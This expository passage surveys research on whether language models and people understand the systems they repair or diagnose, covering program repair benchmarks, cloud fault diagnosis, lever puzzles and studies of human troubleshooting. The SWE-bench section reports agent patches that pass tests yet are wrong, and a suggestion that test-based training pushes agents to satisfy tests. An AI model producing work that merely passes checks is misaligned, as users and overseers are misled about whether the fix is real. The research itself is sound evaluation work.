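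For every model, fewer than half of the new tests were valid. One bug was in a function that compares two objects but didn't check whether they were the same object. Claude's test compared various things with null, the Java value for "nothing", but the faulty program already handled those cases. To expose the bug, a test had to compare an object with itself.

Cai and colleagues also inspected a sample of 812 repairs by hand and judged 590 of them, or 72.7%, to be faulty. In 45.9% of the faulty repairs, the model changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug, even though it had been given the right functions to work on. In another 18.5%, it changed the right code but took the wrong approach.

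About 16% of the faulty repairs passed every test, which implies that roughly 30% of the passing patches in the sample were wrong. One of these patches was for a charting library function that copies a series of data points and crashed when the series was empty. The developers rewrote the function to copy the whole object, including its list of points. Claude added a special case for an empty series and kept the old copying method for everything else.

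The 30% may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers used the developers' fix as their standard. They counted one patch as faulty because it made an exception for two kinds of expression, while the developers' fix made it for only one. Some such differences could be harmless.

### Whether correct answers went with correct repairs

If a model needs to understand a bug in order to repair it, its answers about the bug should be better when its patch works. Cai and colleagues scored the first two kinds of answer with the F1 measure,

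F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's chosen items that are right and R is the share of the right items that it chose. If two tests expose a bug and the model names those two along with two others, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average for patches that passed and the second is the average for patches that failed. For the two rows about lines, the second number leaves out patches that would not compile or ran out of time.

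| Question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing tests | 0.482 / 0.195 | 0.445 / 0.180 | 0.607 / 0.214 |
| Lines run in the faulty program | 0.751 / 0.714 | 0.866 / 0.767 | 0.872 / 0.753 |
| Lines run after the model's patch | 0.779 / 0.697 | 0.922 / 0.757 | 0.707 / 0.482 |

Passing patches score higher in every comparison. Their scores are two and a half to three times as high for exposing tests, but only slightly higher for the lines run in the faulty program. Similarly, half of the new tests that DeepSeek-R1 wrote alongside passing patches were valid, compared with about a quarter of those it wrote alongside failing ones.

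A model's success at patching a bug is loosely connected to its ability to write a valid test for that bug. Depending on the model, between 46% and 68% of the new tests that accompanied a passing patch were invalid. In these cases the model repaired the program, as far as the tests could show, but its new test failed to demonstrate what had been wrong.

The third row comes closest to a test of what happens after an intervention, because the model had to predict the effect of its own edit. GPT-5 repaired the most bugs but had the lowest score on this test among passing patches. It also scored lower than it did on the original program, while the other two models scored higher. Part of the drop could come from trouble keeping track of line numbers in newly written code. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that GPT-5 repaired more bugs because it better predicted the effects of its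 edits.

The association also has an explanation that doesn't involve understanding. An obvious bug is easier to describe and easier to fix, so the two kinds of success would go together even if neither contributed to the other. Large projects add to the effect because they have more tests to choose from. The researchers split these tests into batches of up to 300 and counted a bug as repaired only if the model produced a passing patch for every batch that contained a test that exposed the bug. Cai and colleagues accept that their results are correlational.

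For 404 bugs, some batches included an exposing test and others did not. GPT-5 repaired 113 of these bugs under both conditions, 59 only with an exposing test and 36 only without one. Claude repaired 17 only with an exposing test and 50 only without one. Claude's better result without exposing tests may be an artefact, because a bug counted as repaired here if any batch led to a passing patch. Few tests expose any given bug, so most batches probably lacked one, and the models would have had more attempts under that condition. Still, a model that repairs a bug without an exposing test must be relying mainly on how the code looks.

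### How many passing patches are wrong

Much recent work on repair uses SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 repair tasks from 12 widely used Python projects (Martinez and Franch, 2026, *What's in a Benchmark?*). Most systems that attempt it are agents, which are language models that can search files, edit code and run it, repeating these steps many times. Unlike Defects4J, SWE-bench gives them only a written report of the problem and hides the tests that decide whether the repair counts. A subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that people checked to make sure they were solvable.

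By the end of 2025, the best agent had solved 78.8% of that subset. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score dropped to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

They built the tests in two stages. First, they used GPT-5 to write tests for lines of code that were connected with the fix but that the existing tests never ran. Because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, in the second stage GPT-5 wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests that caught them. In the temperature example, GPT-5 would invent the patch with `best == 0` and then add the test with 0 and −5.

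One task involved Django, a framework for building websites. A function had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. In the original test the password was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it. These patches would have failed for anyone who entered a password as a number.

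Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that rewarding agents for passing tests during training encourages them to satisfy the tests instead of reasoning about what the program should do. That is a reasonable guess, but human programmers also write incomplete fixes, and the researchers did not compare them with agents. An agent could also understand the Django function and still not think of numerical passwords.

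Earlier studies found fewer wrong patches because they used different tests. UTBoost, a previous method for generating extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that 7.8% of the patches SWE-bench had accepted failed tests that developers had already written but the benchmark did not run. Developers wrote those tests before the patches existed, so unlike the tests Yu and colleagues used, they did not target the mistakes that agents tend to make. None of the three percentages is final, since stronger tests might reject more patches.

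Tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests at first rejected valid repairs by checking for details specific to the developers' patch. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message when any clear message would do. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out all 53 tasks instead would give 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the main result does not depend on the corrections. An original benchmark test can have the same flaw, in which case an agent gets no credit for a correct repair.

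A patch can also fix the bug and still be unacceptable to the program's maintainers. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added requirements from real code reviews to 303 repair tasks. One task was to make a function raise an error when it received an unsupported data type, and the added requirement was that the error message should name the type. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 broke an added requirement. The models had been told these requirements in plain language, so such failures are better evidence that they follow instructions unreliably than that they misunderstood the bug.

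### A division bug and a defensive check

Test results show whether an agent succeeded, but not how. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) read through the recorded steps of three agents, called SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus. One of the tasks, sympy-12236, came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The library has a function called `apart`, which splits a fraction into simpler ones, as in

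1 / (x(x + 1)) = 1/x − 1/(x + 1).

For certain expressions, a division of polynomials gave the wrong answer because the program had simplified the expression incorrectly.

SWE-agent reproduced the error and guessed that the program was using whole-number division, which loses fractions. It then added a check that kept the original type of number if the simplified value was not mathematically identical to the original. The developers had instead corrected the function that converts fractions into polynomials, which was closer to the source of the error.

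The repair passed the tests. Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that it showed less mathematical knowledge than the developers' fix, and that such defensive programming can succeed where an agent lacks deep knowledge of the subject. SWE-agent still applied an important principle, that simplifying an expression must not change its value. This principle is enough to recognise and reject a bad simplification, whatever its cause, but not to explain why the conversion went wrong or to correct it for other parts of the library that use it.

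The other two agents also reproduced the error, but they attributed it to the way `apart` handled symbols. Their edits caused new errors, which they tried to fix with more code. OpenHands's final patch passed the tests the agent had run but failed the library's own test of division.

Knowledge of the program mattered more in another task, django-11964, where a field with a fixed set of choices returned values of an unexpected type. Prometheus traced the problem to how the choices were converted to text and made a small change consistent with Django's usual design. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug but misdiagnosed it, and wrote increasingly complicated code that never addressed the cause. These are only two examples, but they show that a general safeguard can be enough in one program, while a repair in another requires knowing how the parts fit together.

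Successful agents often changed different code from the developers. Over 90% of the successful patches changed the same files as the developers' fix, but only about 27% changed the same functions, and far fewer changed exactly the same lines. An error can be corrected in many places, because one function can compensate for a mistake in another. This makes repair easier for a system that doesn't fully understand the program. It also means that a patch's difference from the developers' fix is weak evidence of misunderstanding.

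### Tracing a fault in a cloud service

Repairing a function starts with a function that someone already suspects is faulty. When an online shop stops taking payments, an engineer must first find which of its many programs is at fault, and the program that reports the error is often not the one that caused it. Engineers call this search root cause analysis.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tested language models on 754 faults of 57 types. They introduced each fault into one of two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 component services and a train-ticket service with 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. After confirming that the fault had the intended effect, they recorded what twelve diagnostic tools would show, so that every model could investigate exactly the same failure. Each model received a description of the symptoms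 and had up to 20 steps to name the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of possible answers.

The researchers also recorded which facts would justify each diagnosis. In one case, the shop's currency converter received no requests because its Kubernetes service sent them only to programs with the label "env=production", which the converter's programs lacked. A complete investigation had to establish that the service had nowhere to send requests, that it required the label, and that the programs didn't have it. An agent could get the last two facts separately or from a single configuration file. An agent that checked only the first two could still name the right fault, but Wang and colleagues would mark its evidence as incomplete.

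GPT-5 correctly named both the component and the fault in 68% of cases on each system. Nearly half of these correct answers (33.1% of all cases in the shop and 29.4% in the ticket service) lacked some of the evidence needed to confirm them.

In the shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases but the right type of fault in only 69%. An engineer may sometimes need to know only the component, if restarting or replacing it would cure any of the likely faults, as with the twelve faults and three remedies. In the ticket service, some models identified the type of fault but not the component. For example, they recognised a database failure but blamed the service whose log contained the error.

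Wang and colleagues gave three of the models examples of earlier diagnoses to use as a guide. In the shop, the examples raised all three models' accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points. In the ticket service, they raised one model's accuracy by 5 points but lowered that of the other two by 4 and 8.

### Missing evidence and missing understanding

An agent that skips a check may not know why the check matters, or it may have judged that the answer was already clear enough. That judgment can be sensible. Suppose a log message comes from the same fault 95% of the time, confirming the fault takes two minutes, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes. Skipping the check then wastes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes on average, which is less time than the check takes. If the message came from that fault only 80% of the time, skipping the check would waste six minutes on average, and the check would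 be worth making.

An expert who understood the system would therefore stop early in the first case. A predictor that had only learned which message goes with which fault would also stop early, so the two investigations would look the same.

Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence, drawn from three models including GPT-5. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. Such messages often predict the fault well, so many of these answers look like efficient guesses. They would be less useful for making a repair, because the agent had not confirmed which setting or resource was at fault. In 22%, the agent guessed while the evidence still fitted more than one fault. In the remaining 5%, the agent had found valid evidence that the researchers hadn't listed.

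The sample makes guessing look safer than it is because it contains only correct diagnoses. An agent that guesses from ambiguous evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the sample leaves out those incorrect diagnoses.

A better sign of understanding is whether an agent investigates further when the clues are weak. The researchers had sorted the faults by difficulty before testing any model. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time on the ticket service's medium faults but had complete evidence only 24% of the time, so the early clues were evidently enough to reach the right answer. The hard faults were slowdowns and network problems in which every program could appear healthy. GPT-5 had complete evidence in 2% of these cases and was never right.

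More evidence was available, since Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gathered the complete evidence for 38% of the same hard faults and diagnosed 29% correctly. GPT-5 used an average of seven of its 20 permitted steps across all the ticket-service faults. It may have searched for longer on the hard ones, but if it stopped early there too, that wasn't efficient. To decide when a clue is too weak, a model has to know which other faults could produce it, which is part of knowing how the system works.

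Gathering all the evidence doesn't prove understanding either. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected all the required facts and still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases in the shop and 18.1% in the ticket service.

The benchmark's agents investigate a recording, so they also can't confirm a cause by changing the system, which is one of the best ways to do it. An engineer who suspected the missing label could add it and see whether the currency converter started to receive requests.

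## How people and models learn from few examples

An engineer who adds the missing label and watches the currency converter can learn a lot from one trial because she already knows roughly how the parts fit together. Some cognitive scientists think people learn most things this way. They argue that people need few examples because they look for the causes and parts behind each one, whereas a network that only learns patterns needs thousands. If these scientists are right, fast learning might be a sign that a learner has found the mechanism. Researchers have explored this idea with handwriting, a video game and a puzzle about a locked door.

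### Learning a letter from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared how people and machines learn unfamiliar characters, using a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In each test, the learner saw one example of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing.

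The mechanism behind a written character is a moving pen, and the researchers built a program around that fact. Their program, Bayesian program learning (BPL), treats a character as a few strokes joined in a certain way. For example, the second stroke might start where the first one ended. Each time someone draws the character, the strokes vary a little in shape, size and position, and the pen leaves ink along their path. If ψ is the character, θ one drawing of it and I the resulting picture, BPL assumes that

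P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

The three factors are the probability of such a character, the probability that someone would draw it that way, and the probability that drawing it that way would produce that image.

To recognise a character, BPL infers strokes that could have produced the example image. It then fits those strokes to each of the 20 candidates and picks the one they fit best. If the example is a T, a tilted T with a longer bar differs from it in many pixels, but the same two strokes can produce both. An L has a similar amount of ink, but the T's strokes fit it less well because its bar is at the other end of the stem.

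| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| BPL | 3.3% |
| BPL without its knowledge of how drawings vary | 11.0% |
| BPL with only one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Network designed for one-example tasks | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Simple comparison of the two pictures | 38.8% |

BPL needed only one example of each new character, but it had already learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how much drawings vary. When the researchers cut the 30 alphabets to five, BPL's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the standard network's rose from 13.5% to between 22% and 24%. BPL's model of how a pen draws characters was a strong inductive bias that made up for most of the missing alphabets. However, the researchers had to supply this causal part of BPL, which they describe as "prewired", so the experiment shows what a learner gains from having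 the right mechanism but not how it could discover one.

Lake and colleagues attribute BPL's lead over the networks to its model of how characters are produced. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. BPL learned from recordings of pen strokes as well as pictures, whereas the networks trained only on the pictures. The one-stroke version of BPL also modelled a moving pen, yet it made about as many errors as the standard network. Dividing a character into parts evidently mattered a great deal, but the main results don't include a version that does this without modelling a pen.

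BPL's success also can't show that people use the same method. The researchers' evidence for that comes partly from earlier behavioural studies, which suggest that people recognise new characters in part by inferring the movements that produced them.

BPL and nine people also drew new examples of a character they had seen once. Other people who tried to tell which drawings came from the machine were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BPL could also invent new characters in the style of an alphabet. It used the same knowledge of strokes to recognise, draw and invent characters, a kind of transfer that a pure classifier lacks. People still saw features in the characters that BPL did not capture, such as symmetry and the optional bar across a 7.

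### The clock starts before the game

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, published a year later, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) extended the argument from letters to learning in general. They contrasted recognising patterns with building models that can explain what happened and what else could have happened. They argued that people start building such models early, since infants already expect objects to be solid and to persist when out of sight, and treat other people as having goals.

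Their main example was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learned from the screen and the score alone, trained on 924 hours of play but reached less than 10% of the level of a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them was still close to random play after two hours.

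Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried Frostbite. Within 20 minutes, both had matched or beaten the professional's average score. This was an informal test on two people who already had a view about the result, but few readers will doubt that a person can learn the game in an afternoon.

Lake and colleagues also listed new goals for the same game, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by only a little. A person could attempt any of these straight away, while the DQN would need more training. The list is a thought experiment, but it is a stronger argument than the learning speeds, because a memorised set of good moves is little use to someone who wants to lose, while knowing how the floes and the score work helps with every goal on the list.

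A reviewer of an early draft objected that people and the DQN were solving different tasks, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of related problems and the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this restated their own point, because people "never start completely from scratch". They wanted to know what form the earlier knowledge takes and how people use it.

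The reply is fair, but it means that learning speed can't be used as evidence. Someone who is 20 years old and has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 117,000 hours of experience, and the DQN's 924 hours are less than 1% of that. Who learns from less therefore depends on whether earlier experience is counted. The same is true of language models, which are pretrained before they are given the few examples in a prompt. Extensive past experience could speed up learning whether it consists of causal models or of many narrow patterns.

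Games also favour players with human experience because people made them for other people. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) includes this among the reasons human-like inductive biases work so well on everyday problems. A player new to Frostbite can guess that falling into icy water is bad, whereas for a network that starts from scratch the water is only a patch of coloured pixels.

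### A puzzle with seven levers

A better test would use a mechanism unfamiliar to the learner and check whether knowledge of it carries over. *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) presents a puzzle designed for this purpose. The player is in a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. Each attempt allows three moves, enough to push two levers and then the door, before the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door.

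In a common-cause room, lever A releases levers B, C and D, any of which unlocks the door, so the solutions are A–B, A–C and A–D. In a common-effect room, any of A, B and C releases D, which unlocks the door, so the solutions are A–D, B–D and C–D. The other three levers never move. The positions of the levers change from room to room, but the structure can stay the same.

The researchers divided 240 students into six groups. Two groups worked through five rooms with four active levers. The other four groups first worked through six simpler rooms with three active levers, then one room with four. The last room had the same structure as the earlier ones for half of these students and the other structure for the rest.

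This design separates knowledge of the structure from general practice. Everyone in the last four groups had six rooms to learn how the levers and the door worked. But students needed fewer attempts in common-cause rooms if they had practised on common-cause rooms rather than common-effect rooms, and the reverse held in common-effect rooms, so they must have carried over something about the structure itself.

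Several standard algorithms that learn by trial and reward did not acquire this ability. In a follow-up study, *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave such algorithms 700 attempts in each room and 200 passes through the set of rooms. Three learned to solve the rooms, but training first on three-lever rooms made every algorithm worse at four-lever rooms, except for one algorithm in common-cause rooms.

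The researchers also wrote a program that starts with three possible structures: a simple chain, a common cause and a common effect. It learns which structure the rooms share and, separately, which colours and positions go with levers that move. It went through each room once, with 30 attempts, and its results resembled the students'. As with BPL, the researchers supplied the main ideas. The result shows that a learner with those ideas can transfer what it learns as people do, but it doesn't show that people have the ideas in that form.

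### Four language models in the same room

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about levers, locks and causes, so they do not start from scratch as the older algorithms did. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave the puzzle to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared them with the students from 2018. Each model made about 30 runs on each structure. In the main condition, the models received a written description of the levers, then the result of each move in words.

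Gemini found all three solutions in every run and needed 9.08 attempts on average. The students needed 20.66, and only 65% of them found all three solutions within the limit. GPT-5.2 and Claude also needed fewer attempts than the students, while DeepSeek needed about as many.

In a second experiment, the prompt listed the three solutions to another room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. The table compares the average number of attempts with and without this help. The students' earlier experience was the practice rooms.

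| Learner | Without earlier experience | With earlier experience | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.74 | 12.92 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | −10.5% |

Only the reductions for people and Gemini were statistically significant. Claude's was almost as large as Gemini's, but its results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the reduction.

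Xiang and colleagues focus mainly on when the benefit appeared. After practice, the students needed 4.99 attempts to find their first solution, compared with 8.97 without it. No model improved significantly at that stage. Gemini and DeepSeek improved at the second solution, which took Gemini 1.13 attempts with help and 3.30 without. The researchers conclude that people bring an abstract causal structure into a new room and use it at once, whereas models must first work out which lever has which role there. They describe this difference as qualitative.

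### What the students had learned besides the structure

That conclusion requires the students and the models to have had comparable earlier experience, and they had not. The students had worked through six rooms, with up to 30 attempts in each, before the test room, although Xiang and colleagues write that people transfer a structure after minimal exposure, often a single episode. The models read three solutions to a room they had never explored. Lange and Kording point out that acting on a system and watching the result makes causes much easier to learn, and only the students had done this in the earlier rooms.

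In the 2018 study, the levers that mattered were always grey and the others were always white. Nobody told the students this, but they could soon discover it by trying the levers, because the white ones never moved. In the version for models, the colours could change from one room to the next.

Knowing the colour rule could account for all of the students' head start on the first solution, even if they had learned nothing about causes. Seven levers make 42 ordered pairs, of which three open the door, so someone who tries pairs in random order without repeating any needs an average of (42 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 10.75 attempts to find the first solution. Someone who knows that only the four grey levers matter has 12 pairs to try and needs an average of (12 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 3.25 attempts. The students improved by less than that, from 8.97 to 4.99.

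The colours can't explain everything, because students who had practised on the other structure knew the colour rule too and still did worse. But that result is based on the total number of attempts in the last room, so it doesn't show whether knowing the structure helped students find the first solution or only the later ones.

Knowing the structure should help more with later solutions than with the first. Suppose the first solution is A–B. In a common-cause room, the next step is to keep A and replace B, and in a common-effect room it is to keep B and replace A. A player who knows the structure can choose correctly at once instead of risking attempts on the wrong lever. The structure helps less before the first solution, because every player has to find out by trial which levers move. Gemini needed 1.13 attempts for its second solution, close to the minimum of one, so it was using the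 structure about as well as anyone could at the point where the structure helps most.

Gemini also had less room to improve than the students. Edmonds and colleagues calculated in 2019 that an ideal player needs at most one attempt more than the number of solutions, which is four attempts in these rooms. If four is the minimum, the students saved 6.81 of a possible 16.66 attempts (41%), and Gemini saved 1.75 of a possible 5.08 (34%). That difference is much smaller than the one between 33% and 19%. Without any help, Gemini took 4.75 attempts to find the first solution, slightly fewer than the students took after six rooms of practice.

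The floor does not explain the other models' results. GPT-5.2 could have saved almost 12 attempts but saved none, even though its prompt contained three worked solutions. It failed to use them, possibly because it lacked abstract causal knowledge or because the old lever names interfered in a room where they referred to levers with different roles.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini share their preference for common-cause rooms with people. Edmonds and colleagues reported in 2018 that common-effect rooms took the students significantly more attempts, both in the last of the five baseline rooms and in the rooms after practice. They suggested that the first correct move in a common-effect room leaves more doubt about what to do next. Xiang and colleagues, however, say that the models' bias towards one structure is "absent in human learners". In their own comparison, the students' averages for the two structures,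 19.4 and 22.0 attempts, did not differ significantly.

The second is that the students saw the room on a screen, while the main comparison gave the models text. When the models received only pictures, Gemini still solved every room, but GPT-5.2 solved 39% of the common-cause rooms, down from 100% with text, and 10% of the common-effect rooms, down from 67%. Whether GPT-5.2 does better than the students at this puzzle therefore depends on whether it is given text or pictures.

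Newer models have since replaced all four. The results already differed so much between models of about the same age that they are weak evidence of a limit on language models in general.

### Soup on the table

The lever experiment compares models with people who apply an abstract structure, but people may not usually think that way. In psychological studies, people who can correctly state the rule for even numbers sometimes judge 798 to be odd, and many who correctly judge it even still call it "less even" than 400. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked whether everyday reasoning about causes is similarly inconsistent.

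In one study, 142 people and 46 language models completed short scenarios by choosing between two options for a missing word. In one scenario, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone can answer this correctly. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove. The right answer is that it gets colder, but people often chose "warmer".

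People did much better when the researchers reversed the question. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly inferred that the soup was on the table. Someone who mentally simulated the kitchen should be able to answer both versions.

People chose the right option 71% of the time overall, when guessing would get 50%. Details that should make no difference affected their accuracy. If Milwaukee is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Milwaukee is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. People answered such questions correctly about 64% of the time for distant places and 58% for nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map with fixed directions, while a painting brings to mind a room.

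The same questions tended to be hard for the models. The closest match to people was gemma-4-12b, a small model whose own accuracy was 61%. Across question types, the correlation between people's accuracy and how strongly this model favoured the right option was 0.89. The researchers then found neurons inside models that responded to the particular objects in a scenario, and neurons that responded to its causal structure. When they altered the activity of each kind, the neurons for particular objects mattered more for the resemblance to people.

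Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching. The evidence is good for the smaller models, because the researchers intervened on them. They acknowledge that they could not do the same to people, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

Some of the mistakes may also come from how people read the questions. People normally assume that a speaker mentions the stove for a reason, so they may conclude that it has something to do with the soup. To rule out carelessness, the researchers repeated questions to a second group of 70 people, who tended to make the same mistakes again and even defended them. This is evidence against guessing, but people who had interpreted a question differently would also give the same answer twice. Differences in interpretation explain other mistakes less well. When Ali sits in a wagon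 and pushes on it, the wagon should stay where it is, but people consistently said that it would move.

The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87% of the time, both well above the human average. These models may have a larger stock of patterns or represent the causal structure more abstractly.

Lange and Kording take a position between the two camps. They think people reason with causal models that are incomplete but good enough to act on. A person explains a broken vase by saying that the cat knocked it off the shelf, without needing the physics of brittle fracture. People are so inclined to look for causes that they sometimes see them where there are none. On this view, a rough model put together quickly from familiar pieces would be expected to produce errors like the one about the soup. This view also makes the disagreement hard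 to settle, because a rough enough causal model and a rich enough set of patterns can give the same answers.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

No experiment can give a person and a language model the same past experience, because hours of childhood and billions of words of text have no common unit, and nobody can raise a person without experience of doors. But researchers can vary the relevant part of each learner's experience and measure the effect on that learner. Lake and colleagues did this for machines by reducing the number of alphabets from 30 to five, and Edmonds and colleagues did it for people by switching the structure of the last room.

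The lever puzzle could test people and models in the same way. Both would make their own attempts in six practice rooms, with the model's results kept in its prompt. They would then enter a last room of one of four kinds, with either the old or the new structure and either the old or a new colour for the levers that matter. A learner would do worse when the feature it relies on, whether colour or structure, changed. Each learner's result would be compared only with its own results in other rooms, so any general advantage from people's experience with doors or models' training on web text would largely cancel out.

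People and models would also need the same information in the same form. If the models get text, some people should get text, and if the models get written solutions in place of practice, some people should get those too. The rooms should be hard enough that even the best learner starts well above the minimum, perhaps with more levers or longer combinations. Failures should also be treated the same way for both. The 2018 study left out 15 students who had not solved a single room, so the published averages for people exclude the weakest players.

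Even a perfectly matched comparison of people and models would measure only how quickly each finds the combinations. The new goals for Frostbite suggest that, after the last room, the experimenter could also ask each learner to move as many levers as possible without unlocking the door, or to predict which combinations would still work if lever A were jammed. None would work in a common-cause room, and two would work in a common-effect room. A learner that had only memorised the three solutions could make this prediction by crossing out those that use A, but to move the most levers with the door still locked, it would have to know what each lever does.

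## How people repair things they do not understand

A player who memorises three lever combinations can open the door without knowing why they work. Similarly, a skilled repairer can sometimes find a fault by following a routine that doesn't explain how the machine works.

### Technicians who followed the signal

In 1974, Jens Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen published a study of electronics technicians looking for faults. The technicians described what they were doing as they worked, and the researchers analysed 40 of these accounts in detail. Rasmussen summarised the results in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (1976).

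Under normal workshop conditions, the technicians typically relied on general search routines, taking readings in quick succession and judging each one separately. They needed to know roughly which routes signals usually take through electronic circuits, where it is convenient to measure, and what values to expect there. They could do this without working out how the particular circuit produced its output.

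Suppose an amplifier has eight stages in a row, with a good signal going in and nothing coming out. A technician measures after the fourth stage. If the signal is still there, the fault is in the last four stages, so she measures after the sixth. She then needs one more reading to find the bad stage. She has to know the order of the stages and what a normal reading looks like, but not how a transistor amplifies. If she replaces the whole stage, she may never learn which component in it failed.

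The technicians could also reason about how a circuit worked. When a measurement was unpleasant or risky to take, they thought carefully about what the information they already had implied about the system. Using a routine was therefore partly a sensible choice, because readings are easy to take in a workshop and careful reasoning takes effort. But Rasmussen also found that they stuck to their routines when a little thought would have been quicker. In the amplifier, for instance, a dead indicator lamp that shares a power supply with the last four stages would point straight to the supply.

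People do not say everything they know as they work. Rasmussen also had recordings of operators starting up power stations, but the operators said very little about how they reached their conclusions unless something unfamiliar happened. He inferred that experienced operators have a "process feel", a subconscious model of how the plant behaves. If he was right, a person can have a useful model of a system without being able to describe it. The technicians' records were more detailed, so they are better evidence that the technicians relied mainly on routines.

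Rasmussen studied these habits because they can cause accidents. Operators in an unfamiliar situation often misjudged the state of the plant, and he suspected they were applying procedures that had worked for more common problems, such as a broken instrument. An operator who has seen many faulty gauges may dismiss an alarming reading that is correct. The habit, like a network's shortcut, fails when a cue no longer indicates what it usually does.

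### Devices that people thought they understood

Most people can use a zip, and many can free a stuck one. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand such devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the way 48 items worked. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next. Finally, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

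Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also reports that adults judge their knowledge of procedures much more accurately. People who claim to know how to free a stuck zip are therefore probably better judges of their own knowledge than people who claim to know how a zip works.

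One possible reason is that people confuse the two kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks, "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. When a researcher asks the same question about a zip, people may rate how well they can use one.

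The usual explanation for the lower ratings is that people notice gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain a device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on this. In three studies, trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip said they knew less about how snow forms. Trying to explain a zip can't have revealed gaps in their knowledge of snow, so it may have made them more cautious about their knowledge in general. The size of the drop is therefore an unreliable measure of how little people know about any one device.

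Participants in these experiments also didn't have to repair anything. The results are evidence that people overestimate how well they can explain devices they use every day, but they don't show how well someone must be able to explain a device before they can repair it.

### A wheel that got faster

A 2019 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Maxime Derex and colleagues tested two explanations of how people came to make tools as good as bows and kayaks. The first is that people managed it mainly through their ability to reason about causes. The second is that each generation kept small improvements, which nobody needed to understand. The study measured both performance and understanding.

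The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The participants were students in France. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next participant then saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Each chain had five people, and 14 chains did this version of the task. Participants earned more for faster wheels, both their own and the next person's.

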